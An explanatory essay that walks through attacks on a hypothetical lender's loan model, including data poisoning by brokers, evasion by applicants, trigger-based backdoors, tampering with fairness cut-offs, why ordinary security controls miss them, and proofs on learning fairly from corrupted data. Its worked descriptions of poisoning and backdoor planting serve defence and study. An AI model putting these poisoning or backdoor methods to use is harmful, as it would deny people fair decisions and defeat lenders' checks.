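# Attacks on machine learning that ordinary security controls miss, and how they can undo bias mitigation

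## How a model is built, attacked and corrected for bias

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a collection of past examples. This gives attackers openings that ordinary software does not have. Someone who supplies a few of the examples, or carefully chooses an input, may change what the system decides without stealing a password or finding a bug in the code. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning.

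Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, noted that most of this research had examined accuracy and not fairness. Fairness here means that a system treats groups of people, such as men and women, equally. Developers of lending, hiring or bail systems can take steps to reduce unequal treatment, known as bias mitigation, but an attacker may be able to undo those steps.

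An experiment on a public dataset can show that an attacker is able to make a model unfair, and a harder experiment can show this even for a model trained to be fair. Neither would show that anyone has done this to a deployed system. These three claims need separate evidence, but people often treat them as one when discussing the subject.

### From loan records to loan decisions

A hypothetical lender wants a model to decide on personal loans. It first gathers 10,000 records of past loans. Each record holds what the applicant stated (income, job, debts, postcode), what a credit bureau reported, and the applicant's sex and age group, which the lender keeps to check for unequal treatment. Characteristics used to compare groups in this way are called protected attributes. The records come from the lender's own branches, independent brokers and a data vendor. Many people can therefore affect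 the records without access to the lender's computers. Applicants can do so through what they write on the form, brokers through the files they choose to forward, and the vendor through the data it sells.

Every record then needs a label, the answer that the model should learn to predict. Here 1 means that the borrower repaid and 0 that the borrower defaulted. Someone has to choose what counts as a default. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) analysed American credit data in which a person counted as in default after failing to pay a debt for at least 90 days on any one account over the next 18 to 24 months. At the invented lender, collections staff enter most labels and an outside contractor settles the disputed ones. Either can enter a wrong label, by mistake or on purpose.

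During training, a program searches for parameters (or weights) that make the model's predictions fit the labels. The lender's engineers pick the settings, but they import open-source libraries and may start from a model that another company trained. Whoever controls a library or a starting model can influence the final model.

Before training, the engineers set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 records for testing. They compare the model's predictions with the labels on these records, overall and for each group. The test's weakness is that its records came through the same branches, brokers and vendor as the rest. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, note that the usual methods for training fair models assume that fairness on the available data will carry over to later decisions, but in many applications both the training and validation data are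 unreliable. A sounder check would use trusted reference data, which the attacker could not have tampered with. Such data is expensive, and a lender that buys records in bulk may have none.

In daily use the model is one component among several. Software turns an application form into numbers, the model returns a score between 0 and 1, and the system approves the loan if the score exceeds a cut-off of, say, 0.60, unless a separate filter blocks it. The inference pipeline is everything between the form and the decision. In a chatbot it would also include the prompt, which is the text the model receives, including any instructions the operator has added. The training pipeline is everything from collecting the records to the finished model. Applicants control what enters the inference pipeline, while administrators control the cut-off and the filter and can change either within a minute without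 retraining the model.

The two pipelines also feed each other. Loans that the lender grants this year become training records for next year's model, so a person who influences this year's applications also influences some of that model's training data.

### Attacks on the loan model

The terminology for attacks is not quite settled. The most widely usable reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

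Data poisoning means adding, altering or selecting training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wishes. A broker could send the lender 200 fabricated files of women defaulting, and the next model would score women lower. The broker could also push the model the same way with only genuine records, by forwarding every default by a woman and holding back the women who repaid. Each individual record would then pass an audit. Experimenters often use optimisation to compute the most damaging records.

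The poisoning rate is the size of the attacker's data relative to the training data, but studies use different denominators. Mehrabi and colleagues divide the number of attacker's records by the number of genuine ones, so adding 100 fabricated records to 1,000 genuine ones gives a rate of 10%, although the fabricated records make up only 9.1% of the combined file. Konstantinov and Lampert keep the file the same size and let the attacker overwrite part of it, so a rate of 10% also removes about a tenth of the lender's genuine records.

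An adversarial input is a single input crafted to make a model err, without any change to the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues call this attack evasion. An applicant who would probably default might discover that the number of open accounts strongly affects the model's score, merge three small debts into one, and score just above the cut-off while owing the same total. The best-known cases involve images, such as altered stop signs that a vision model misclassifies as speed limit signs.

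A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose the loan model works normally except that it approves anyone who asks for exactly 7,431 dollars. Tests on ordinary records will almost never contain that amount, so the accuracy figures and group comparisons look fine. The attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training records, tampering with the training code or editing the model itself. An attacker who uses poisoned data must influence both the training set, to plant the behaviour, and the live input, to trigger it.

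Model tampering changes the model's parameters, its internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for each input) or the settings around it. A contractor with write access to the model file could alter the parameters that respond to age, but raising the cut-off for applicants over 60 from 0.60 to 0.75 would be simpler. NIST's closest term, model poisoning, is narrower because it covers control of the parameters, and changing the cut-off does not alter them.

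Access control and file integrity checks could catch some of this tampering, but they are much less likely to catch it when a broker submits the files through the proper channel.

### Threat models and motives

The claim that a model can be attacked means little without a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can access.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, as when an attacker knows the type of model but not its parameters. Researchers assume white-box knowledge to test a system against the worst case, so a successful attack under that assumption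 does not mean that an outsider could repeat it. The taxonomy also classifies attacks by the attacker's access, which can include control over training data, labels, test inputs, the model or the source code, as well as the ability to send queries.

Konstantinov and Lampert define their attacker in unusual detail. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, the true distribution of the data and every record in the set, and has unlimited computing power. A random draw marks each record with a fixed probability below one half, and the attacker may replace the marked records with anything but may not change the others. The learner sees only the corrupted data. No real broker has such powers, but studying so strong an attacker is useful because a defence that holds against it also holds against every weaker attacker that the model covers. However, a real broker may be unable to carry out an attack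 that needs all of this knowledge.

An attacker may aim to make a model unfair. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that someone might bias credit or loan decisions for profit, or make a government agency's model look unfair to damage the agency's standing. They offer both as possibilities, not as cases they had observed. Hostility towards a group is another conceivable motive. Applied to the loan model, these goals call for different attacks. A broker whose clients are mostly men gains if the model favours men, and wants nobody to notice, so overall accuracy should stay high. Someone who wants to discredit the lender needs the bias to become public, and it hardly matters which group suffers. Someone who wants to keep women from getting loans has to lower their approvals specifically, and may accept a less accurate model.

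Attacks on fairness fit best under integrity violations in NIST's index of attacks, which has no separate class for them. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes a system produce the predictions the attacker wants.

### Measuring unequal treatment

Common fairness measures can give conflicting results for the same decisions, so whether an attack on fairness has worked depends on the measure used. Let $A$ be the applicant's group, let $Y=1$ mean the applicant would repay, and let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean the system approves the loan. Here, a deserving applicant is one who would repay.

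The demographic parity gap, also called the statistical parity difference, compares approval rates:

$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)\right|$$

The equal opportunity gap compares approval rates among deserving applicants only. Statisticians call that rate the true positive rate:

$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)\right|$$

The equalized odds gap also takes in the false positive rate, the share of eventual defaulters whom the system approves, and reports whichever difference is larger:

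$$\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y)\right|$$

Suppose the loan model handles 100 men and 100 women as follows.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 24 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and approved | 14 | 6 |
| All approved | 62 | 30 |

The system approves 62% of men and 30% of women, a demographic parity gap of 32 percentage points. Among those who would repay, it approves 48 of 60 men (80%) and 24 of 40 women (60%), so the equal opportunity gap is 20 points. Among those who would default, it approves 14 of 40 men (35%) and 6 of 60 women (10%), a difference of 25 points. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences for repayers and defaulters, so it is 25 points.

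An attacker could change which women the system approves, so that it still approves 30 but only 6 of them would repay and 24 would default. The demographic parity gap stays at 32 points, so a lender that monitors only approval rates would notice no change. The equal opportunity gap rises from 20 to 65 points, because the approval rate among women who would repay has fallen to 15%.

Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity in general because it lets a lender pick qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, so long as the percentages match. They add that it can rule out a perfect predictor. In the table, a model that approved exactly those who would repay would accept 60% of men and 40% of women, so its demographic parity gap would be 20 points, while the other two gaps would be zero. The advantage of demographic parity is that a lender can measure it without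 knowing outcomes. The lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so in daily use it can only estimate the other two gaps. Any false labels also distort those two gaps.

None of the measures proves that a model is fair. Hardt and colleagues described two hypothetical scenarios. In one, the best score depends directly on group membership, and in the other it depends only on a feature such as wealth. The scores, outcomes and groups have the same joint distribution in both, so no test that uses only those quantities can tell the scenarios apart. The researchers recommend using the gaps to find concerns that need further scrutiny.

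### Correcting the bias

Deleting the protected attribute from the records may not remove discrimination, because other columns, such as occupation or type of relationship, can stand in for it. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, tested this on several datasets, measuring discrimination as the demographic parity gap. On Dutch census data, removing sex cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 points. On the Census Income data, where the task is to predict who earns over 50,000 dollars a year, the gap rose from 16.5 to 16.7 points.

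Developers therefore intervene more actively, in the data (pre-processing), the training (in-processing) or the outputs (post-processing). Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications on tabular data and found that 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with some counted more than once. The choice often depends on what the developer can access. According to *AI Fairness 360* (2018), which describes a software toolkit of such methods, a developer who can change neither the data nor the training can use only post-processing. A method's requirements can also be hard to find. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, examined the documentation of five fairness toolkits and found no consistency in where, or even whether, it stated basics such as the compatible data and the fairness guarantee.

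Reweighing is a pre-processing method. It leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more during training. Each record's weight is the share of the data that its combination of group and label would have if the two were unrelated, divided by the share that it actually has:

$$W(a,y) = \frac{P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)}{P(A=a,\,Y=y)}$$

Kamiran and Calders illustrate reweighing with ten job applicants, five men of whom four succeeded and five women of whom two did. Half of the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants succeeded, so if success did not depend on sex, successful women would make up 30% of the data. They make up only 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. Unsuccessful women each get 0.67, successful men 0.75 and the one unsuccessful man 2. After weighting, both groups have a success rate of 60%.

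The method uses only the group and label of each training record, which makes it simple but also lets anyone who can add records change the weights. If someone adds two fabricated successful women to the example, the weight of a successful woman falls from 1.5 to about 1.17. The weighted data still looks perfectly balanced, but half of the successful women in it are fabricated. After training, the weights are no longer used, and the correction remains only in the model's parameters. Even without tampering, the correction may be incomplete, because a model trained on balanced data can still make biased decisions. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, report that models trained on pre-processed data still showed substantial unfairness in practice.

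Their own method belongs to in-processing and puts the limit on the decisions directly. Among all the classifiers $h$ that the developer is willing to consider, it looks for the one with the fewest errors that also keeps each group's approval rate close to the overall rate:

$$\min_h P(h(X) \neq Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|P(h(X)=1 \mid A=a) - P(h(X)=1)\right| \le c \ \text{ for every group } a$$

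Here $X$ is the applicant's data and $c$ is the slack the developer allows. With two groups of equal size, a slack of 5 points permits a demographic parity gap of up to 10 points. Similar limits, applied separately to applicants who would repay and those who would default, enforce equalized odds.

To solve this, Agarwal and colleagues set up a game between two procedures. One trains an ordinary classifier on examples that each carry a penalty for misclassification. The other checks which limits the classifier breaks and raises the penalties to discourage those breaches, especially the worst one. The rounds continue until neither procedure could gain more than a small preset amount by changing its choice. The result is usually a set of classifiers, and the system draws one at random for each decision. Training needs the features, label and protected attribute of every record, but daily use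 does not need the protected attribute. The correction is again stored in parameters, along with the probabilities of drawing each classifier. The limits hold for the training data, up to sampling error, so if an attacker has manipulated that data, the procedure will equalise the wrong numbers.

Post-processing adjusts the cut-offs without changing the trained model. In the table above, the lender could lower the cut-off for women until 32 of the 40 who would repay are above it, which matches the men's 80% and closes the equal opportunity gap. More women who would default would also get loans. Equalized odds is harder to reach, since one cut-off per group can rarely match both rates. Hardt and colleagues solve this with two cut-offs per group and a random draw for applicants who score between them.

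Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that breaks even when 82% of its borrowers avoid default. A single cut-off for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Cut-offs that ensured equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Agarwal and colleagues object that post-processing is not guaranteed to find the most accurate fair classifier. Hardt and colleagues had proved that it comes close when the underlying score is close to the best possible one, so the proof is less reassuring for a lender with a poor score.

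Setting the cut-offs requires the scores, groups and outcomes of a sample of past applicants, but applying them requires only a new applicant's score and group. The correction is a few numbers in a settings file or database outside the model. Anyone who can edit those numbers can cancel the correction without changing the model file that passed its tests.

Group-specific cut-offs also raise a legal problem, because the system must read the protected attribute when it makes a decision. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars discrimination on these and other grounds in all aspects of a credit transaction, so separate cut-offs by race or sex would at least invite a challenge. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no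 longer charge women less than men. American credit rules are changing. In August, Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* that seven agencies had withdrawn guidance encouraging special credit programmes for underserved communities. In October, two organisations sued over the narrowing of the regulation that implements the credit act (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither development directly concerns cut-offs, but a lender that wants to use them would need current legal advice for each country and each kind of decision.

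## What ordinary security controls check and what they miss

Most organisations already protect their computers with conventional security controls: access control, patching, malware scanning, encryption, file integrity checks, logging and change control. The hypothetical lender could run all seven without a lapse and still train its loan model on a broker's fabricated files. But the same controls would probably stop a stranger from rewriting the model's parameters. Only some attacks on machine learning therefore lie outside traditional cybersecurity, though people often describe them all that way. Which ones do depends on what each control verifies.

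### The controls one by one

Access control checks whether a person or program has permission for an action. A broker's job includes sending loan files to the lender, so if the broker uploads 200 invented files of women defaulting, the system accepts them. It would also accept false labels from the contractor who settles disputed labels, because that contractor has permission to change them. Access control would block a former broker whose account the lender had closed, or a marketing employee who tried to edit the training records. Vassilev and colleagues suggest using access control, along with checks on the data itself, to reduce some of the risk from poisoning aimed at chosen targets.

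Permissions are less useful when the training data comes from the web, because developers cannot set permissions on servers they don't control. According to Vassilev and colleagues, usually no single organisation controls all the data behind a large general-purpose model, and many datasets are only lists of labels and links to files on other people's servers.

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading data in storage or in transit, and the usual protocols for sending data also reveal whether someone altered it on the way. Neither detects false data that a dishonest broker put in the files before sending them.

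File integrity checks rely on a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so a matching hash shows that the file has not changed since its hash was first recorded. A file that already contained invented figures at that point will still pass the check. A model trained on poisoned records also passes, because nobody has changed the model's file since training.

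Digital signatures add proof of who supplied or changed the data. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to sign original datasets and to have whoever revises the data sign the revision. A signature on the invented loan files would prove that the broker sent them, which would help an investigator later, but the files would still enter the training data. The agencies acknowledge a similar limit for content credentials, which are signed notes on a file's origin and edits. The notes give context about the content's origin but cannot establish that the content is true.

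Malware scanners look for code that matches known threats or behaves suspiciously. A poisoned loan record contains no code, only ordinary values such as an income, a postcode and a default. A backdoored model also consists mostly of numbers. Scanning can help find ordinary malware hidden in model files that can run code when opened, but it cannot show what the numbers will make the model do. Vassilev and colleagues note that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights in the way they can often audit open-source software.

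Patching replaces faulty code with a corrected version. The lender needs it, since a known flaw in an imported library could let an intruder run programs on the training server. In a poisoned loan model, however, the code may be working correctly. The training program found parameters that fit the records, but some of the records were false. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a 2022 workshop of security, machine learning and legal specialists, explains that such flaws generally come from a complex interaction between the training data and the training algorithm. Developers often cannot predict them before training the model. Repair may require retraining, which can be expensive or infeasible and may make the model worse on ordinary inputs. The lender's small model would be cheap to retrain, but the lender would first have to find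 the false records, because retraining on the same records would bring the same behaviour back.

Logging records who did what and when. The entry for the broker's invented files would look like the entry for any other upload. Once somebody suspects the broker, the lender can use the logs to find every record that came from the broker's account. Logs can also show that an applicant has sent dozens of nearly identical applications to learn how the score reacts, but only if someone looks for that pattern. Musser and colleagues warn that detecting some attacks takes machine learning or data science expertise, which many security teams may not have.

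Change control requires someone to review and approve a change before it takes effect. Reviewers may read new code line by line, but few would read 10,000 loan records, and retraining on the latest loans is routine. If overall accuracy looks normal, the reviewer will probably approve the new model.

Approval also covers only the version the reviewer saw. Engineers often quantise a model, which means storing its parameters at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can exploit this step with a language model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after quantisation. A team that tested only the original would put an untested model into use.

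The seven controls do even less to stop adversarial inputs than poisoned records. The applicant who merges debts to get past the cut-off has permission to apply, the form contains no malicious code, and neither the model nor its settings have changed, so the request passes as valid.

### What the controls do stop

Many attacks on a model require a break-in or an unauthorised change. Conventional controls work well against these, as the loan example shows.

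| Target | What the controls can block or expose | What passes them |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | An intruder edits stored records. Access control blocks the edit, or a changed hash exposes it. | A broker submits invented files, or only selected genuine ones. |
| Labels | Someone alters labels after staff have entered and signed them. | The contractor who settles disputes enters wrong labels. |
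| Model parameters | Someone replaces the model file, and its hash no longer matches. | Training on poisoned records produces harmful parameters. |
| Cut-offs and filters | One employee changes a cut-off. Change control demands a second person's approval, and the log names the employee. | The lender computes cut-offs from poisoned data and approves them properly. |
| Applications | An intruder alters an application between the form and the model. | An applicant crafts a valid application. |

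An attack falls outside conventional security when the attacker uses only permissions the organisation has granted and does the harm through the content of the data. If the attacker has to break in, or change a file or setting without approval, conventional controls apply. They may still fail, for instance if the lender keeps its cut-offs in a database that change control does not cover.

How well ordinary security protects a bias correction depends on where the developer stores it. A hash and a second approver can guard separate cut-offs for each group once the lender has set them, but they cannot protect reweighing from false training records.

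Good security also limits what attackers know. Raff, Benaroch and Farris point out in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that an attacker with full knowledge of a model has often gained it through an earlier data theft. They cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. The tests concerned evasion in realistic settings, so the figures do not apply to poisoned loan records, but they give a lender another reason to keep its model and data secret.

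### How official documents divide the field

The main official documents all treat poisoned data as a security problem. They differ on how separate it is from the rest of cybersecurity, and they give little attention to bias as a possible goal for attackers.

In the latest edition of NIST's taxonomy (March 2025), Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the computers that host a model to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. The division is not strict, because they also include attackers who control a model's source code and suppliers who put malicious code into its components. They conclude that developers will need to combine methods from machine learning and cybersecurity.

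Subpopulation poisoning is the class of attack in the taxonomy that comes closest to an attack on fairness. The attacker chooses a group defined by shared features, such as women with short credit histories, and adds poisoned records so that the model errs on the whole group. In tabular data, the attacker only has to mislabel the added records. The attacker needs to know little about the model, and the number of poisoned records required grows in proportion to the size of the group. Vassilev and colleagues do not connect this attack to discrimination. They discuss fairness as one of several desirable properties that can conflict, and warn that a system optimised to resist adversarial attacks may become less fair. A lender that optimises its model in this way could therefore make its bias worse.

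MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies. Its broad categories of damage include financial, reputational and societal harm. An attack that made a lender discriminate could fit any of these.

The European telecommunications standards body ETSI defines AI security as a subset of cybersecurity in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), but argues that AI needs special attention because of risks such as data poisoning. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a British government code of practice. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw conflicting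 standards. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal and include securing the supply chain, documenting data and monitoring the system's behaviour. Neither the principles' titles nor the standard's definitions mention bias. However, ETSI defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data to compromise a system's performance or behaviour, which is broad enough to include a change in how the system treats women.

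In their joint guidance, the NSA and its partners note that models learn their decision logic from data, so anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. They group the risks into the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift, which is gradual change in the data a system receives. A broker's attack could belong under either of the first two. The agencies tell organisations to check third-party data before accepting it and to protect it afterwards, and to consider asking suppliers to certify that it contains no known compromised data. Because that certification covers only known compromises, a vendor could honestly certify a dataset whose poisoned records nobody had found.

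NIST's guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act creates legal duties. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Article 15 requires these systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and adversarial inputs.

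The two articles cover bias and attacks separately. Article 10 treats bias as a defect in the data, and Article 15 mentions it only for systems that keep learning in use, whose biased outputs may shape their later inputs. The duties would still overlap for the loan model. Lower scores for women are altered outputs, whatever the attacker's motive, and the duty to look for bias in the data applies however the bias got there. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may not cover a broker who has permission to supply data, although the lender could argue that it never authorised the broker to manipulate the model.

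As passed in 2024, the Act applied both articles to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender should check the current consolidated text before relying on either date.

Musser and colleagues explain that many provisions of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, apply only to someone who gained access without authorisation or exceeded their authorisation. Many attacks on machine learning involve neither. The Act also forbids damaging a protected computer without authorisation, and its definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of data. The workshop advised against a new offence of "AI hacking", partly because it might criminalise too much and partly because other laws probably cover malicious attacks already. A broker who invented files would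 risk a fraud charge, but the case would be harder to make against one who forwarded only genuine defaults by women, because that broker would have written nothing false.

### The dispute over existing practice

Security specialists give each publicly known software flaw an identifier, score its severity, and coordinate between the person who found it and the company that must fix it. Musser and colleagues report that workshop participants thought this process broad enough to cover many flaws in AI systems. The participants saw differences between AI systems and ordinary software, but none large enough to justify a separate process.

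Those differences would complicate the routine. Some companies retrain their models continually, so a flaw may disappear before anyone has catalogued it, and a fix for one version may not work on another. When no complete fix exists, companies are more likely to leave a flawed system running and limit the damage. It is also often unclear what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone who wears sunglasses to make facial recognition harder. The loan applicant who merges debts is a similar case, since the lender may call the merging manipulation even though a debt adviser would call it sensible.

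The workshop used a standard definition of a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. An attack on fairness may not meet that definition, because a lender's security policy may not cover equal treatment. If women's approval rates fell, staff would probably report it to the team that handles discrimination, which might look for a mistake in development and never consider an attacker. Several participants thought that AI vulnerabilities resembled algorithmic bias more than software flaws in some respects, and the workshop recommended that the two research communities consult each other. That advice suits this attack particularly well, because the team that hears about the fall in approvals doesn't hold the logs.

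Raff and colleagues make a different argument. They do not doubt that attacks are possible, but they think that most companies should not pay for robust models, meaning models that attackers cannot easily manipulate. Attacks are often unlikely, in their view, and cheaper remedies exist outside the model. They compare the cost of errors from an ordinary model with that from a robust one, and the two break even when

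$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

$A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ is the drop in accuracy from using the robust model instead, and $p$ is the share of decisions under attack. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The equation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model errs equally often on attacks and other inputs.

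If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the equation reduces to $z = Ap$. Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of decisions are under attack. The robust model is then worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, so it can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training also takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. That would deter a company with a large vision model, but it matters much less to the lender, which could train a simple model on its 8,000 remaining records in minutes.

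Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of equal costs is doubtful for loans. A lender can pursue an ordinary defaulter through the courts, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error and the other figures stay the same, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises from just under 1 point to about 8.7 points. So the recommendation depends heavily on numbers a lender would have to estimate.

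Raff and colleagues consider evasion by an outsider realistic, and their cheaper remedies would work fairly well against it. A fixed rule on total debt, applied alongside the model, would remove most of the benefit of merging debts. Identity checks would make it harder to submit many trial applications, and retraining every quarter would make the trick outdated.

They rate poisoning as unrealistic for outsiders and impractical even for attackers with full knowledge. These ratings are their own judgement and apply to an average company. They argue that poisoning often fails, that companies can supervise their data suppliers and go back to older data, and that an attacker who must change a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. Vassilev and colleagues also consider poisoning difficult in practice, though they list a few recorded cases.

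This reasoning is persuasive if the attacker is a broker who wants money. Overstating one client's income could win that client a loan today. Poisoned records, by contrast, would have no effect until the lender retrained its model, and would then help rival brokers' male clients too. The reasoning is weaker if the attacker wants to exclude women or embarrass the lender, because lying on individual applications would achieve neither. Poisoning the records may also take little effort, since a broker already sends files every week.

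For poisoning, Raff and colleagues propose that companies cryptographically sign each record together with its label, so that any later change can be detected. They accept that an attacker could still corrupt data before labelling or get a job as a labeller. The loan model is open to both, through the broker and the contractor. The broker who forwards only genuine defaults would not need to corrupt any records. Quarterly retraining makes an evasion trick outdated, but it also gives the broker a new opportunity to poison the model each quarter.

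Their other main remedy is to audit a random sample of decisions against carefully checked answers. The lender can do this only for loans it granted, so the audit would miss the women whom a fairness attack caused it to refuse. It could approve some refused applicants at random to see whether they repay, but this would lead to more defaults.

Raff and colleagues mention in passing that an attacker might force a loan system to discriminate, but their cost equation counts only costs to the company. When the model wrongly refuses a woman a loan, she bears most of the harm, and the lender loses a profitable customer without knowing it unless a regulator or journalist notices. The equation also counts attacks decision by decision, but a single poisoning campaign can affect every later decision about women, even though none of those applicants is an attacker.

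In a preprint of the paper, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) named banks and other financial institutions among the organisations at special risk, because a successful attack can be so profitable. They advised such organisations to catalogue their models and the plausible attacks on each, make the riskiest models more robust, and change the surrounding procedures. By that advice, the lender should not rely on conclusions about the average company. Its risk assessment would need to count both the money the lender might lose and the applicants the model wrongly refuses.

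## What has been proved about learning fairly from corrupted data

Several researchers have studied whether a lender that distrusts some of its records could, even in principle, make up for them with more data or a better fairness method. Their theorems cover every possible learning method, but they depend on exact assumptions about the attacker and the data.

### The malicious noise model

Most of the proofs use malicious noise, a model of corrupted data that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. Konstantinov and Lampert base their attacker on it. The attacker knows the learning method and the data distribution but can overwrite only randomly selected records. Each record has the same probability α of being selected, so if α = 1%, the attacker could replace about 100 of 10,000 records.

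When the attacker's records are drawn at random, the records he cannot touch remain a fair sample of the population, so the result is much the same as if a broker, who controls only his own files, had added invented records to an honest file. Adding 100 invented records to 9,900 genuine ones corresponds to α = 1%. The ratio α/(1 − α), which appears throughout the proofs, is the number of invented records per genuine record. Mehrabi and colleagues count their poisoning rate this way too.

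A broker who withholds the records of women who repaid is more like the attacker in a stronger model called nasty noise, who also chooses which records to replace. This attacker can do everything an attacker can do under malicious noise, so the impossibility results for malicious noise also hold under nasty noise.

The damage to accuracy is roughly the size of the attacker's share of the training data. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates the classic result that a learner can guarantee an error rate of ε on every distribution only if the malicious noise rate α is below ε/(1 + ε). For an error rate of 5%, α must be below about 4.8%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that a learner can hold its error to about the noise rate even under nasty noise, if it already knows the distribution of the unlabelled examples. Damage to fairness can be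 much larger than the attacker's share, because it also depends on the size of the groups.

### Two populations, one training file

Let $P_0$ be the smaller group's share of the population and $P_1$ the larger group's. Konstantinov and Lampert's Theorem 1 states that there is a set of candidate rules on which every learning method can fail. For each method, some population and some attacker exist such that, with probability at least one half, the method picks a rule whose demographic parity gap exceeds that of a better candidate by at least

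$$\min\left\{\frac{\alpha}{2P_0P_1(1-\alpha)},\ 1\right\}$$

The chosen rule is also less accurate, by at least $\min\{\alpha/(1-\alpha),\ 2P_0P_1\}$.

The proof constructs two populations that require different rules, then shows that an attacker can make them produce the same training data. Suppose that 5% of the lender's applicants are over 70 and that the model's only input is which of four districts an applicant lives in. Everyone in the North is younger and would repay, and everyone in the South is older and would default. The East and the West each have about 0.5% of applicants, and the lender does not know which of the two populations it has.

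| District | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| East | Older, would repay | Younger, would default |
| West | Younger, would default | Older, would repay |

The lender has two candidate rules. Both approve applicants from the North and refuse those from the South, but one also approves the East and the other the West. In the first population, the rule that approves the East is right for every applicant. The rule that approves the West is wrong for everyone in the East and West, who together make up about 1% of applicants.

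If the first population is the real one, the attacker invents younger defaulters in the East and older repayers in the West. A file of 10,000 records then contains about 50 genuine older repayers and about 50 invented younger defaulters from the East. The West also has about 50 older repayers and about 50 younger defaulters. If the second population is the real one, the attacker invents older repayers in the East and younger defaulters in the West, and the file looks exactly the same. Whichever rule the lender's method picks, it is wrong for one of the populations. If the method chooses at random, it is still wrong at least half the time for at least one population.

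In the first population, the right rule approves 10.1% of older applicants and 99.5% of younger ones, a gap of 89.4 points. The wrong rule approves no older applicants and all younger ones, so the gap rises by 10.6 points to 100. The theorem guarantees only this increase. The gap is already very large under the right rule because most older applicants in this invented population would default.

The increase can also start from zero. If α is about 8.7% and the East and West are correspondingly larger, the right rule approves 95% of both groups, while the wrong one still approves every younger applicant and no older ones.

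| Smaller group's share | Increase in the gap at α = 1% | α at which the increase reaches 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | 33.3% |
| 20% | 3.2 points | 24.2% |
| 5% | 10.6 points | 8.7% |
| 1% | 51.0 points | 1.9% |

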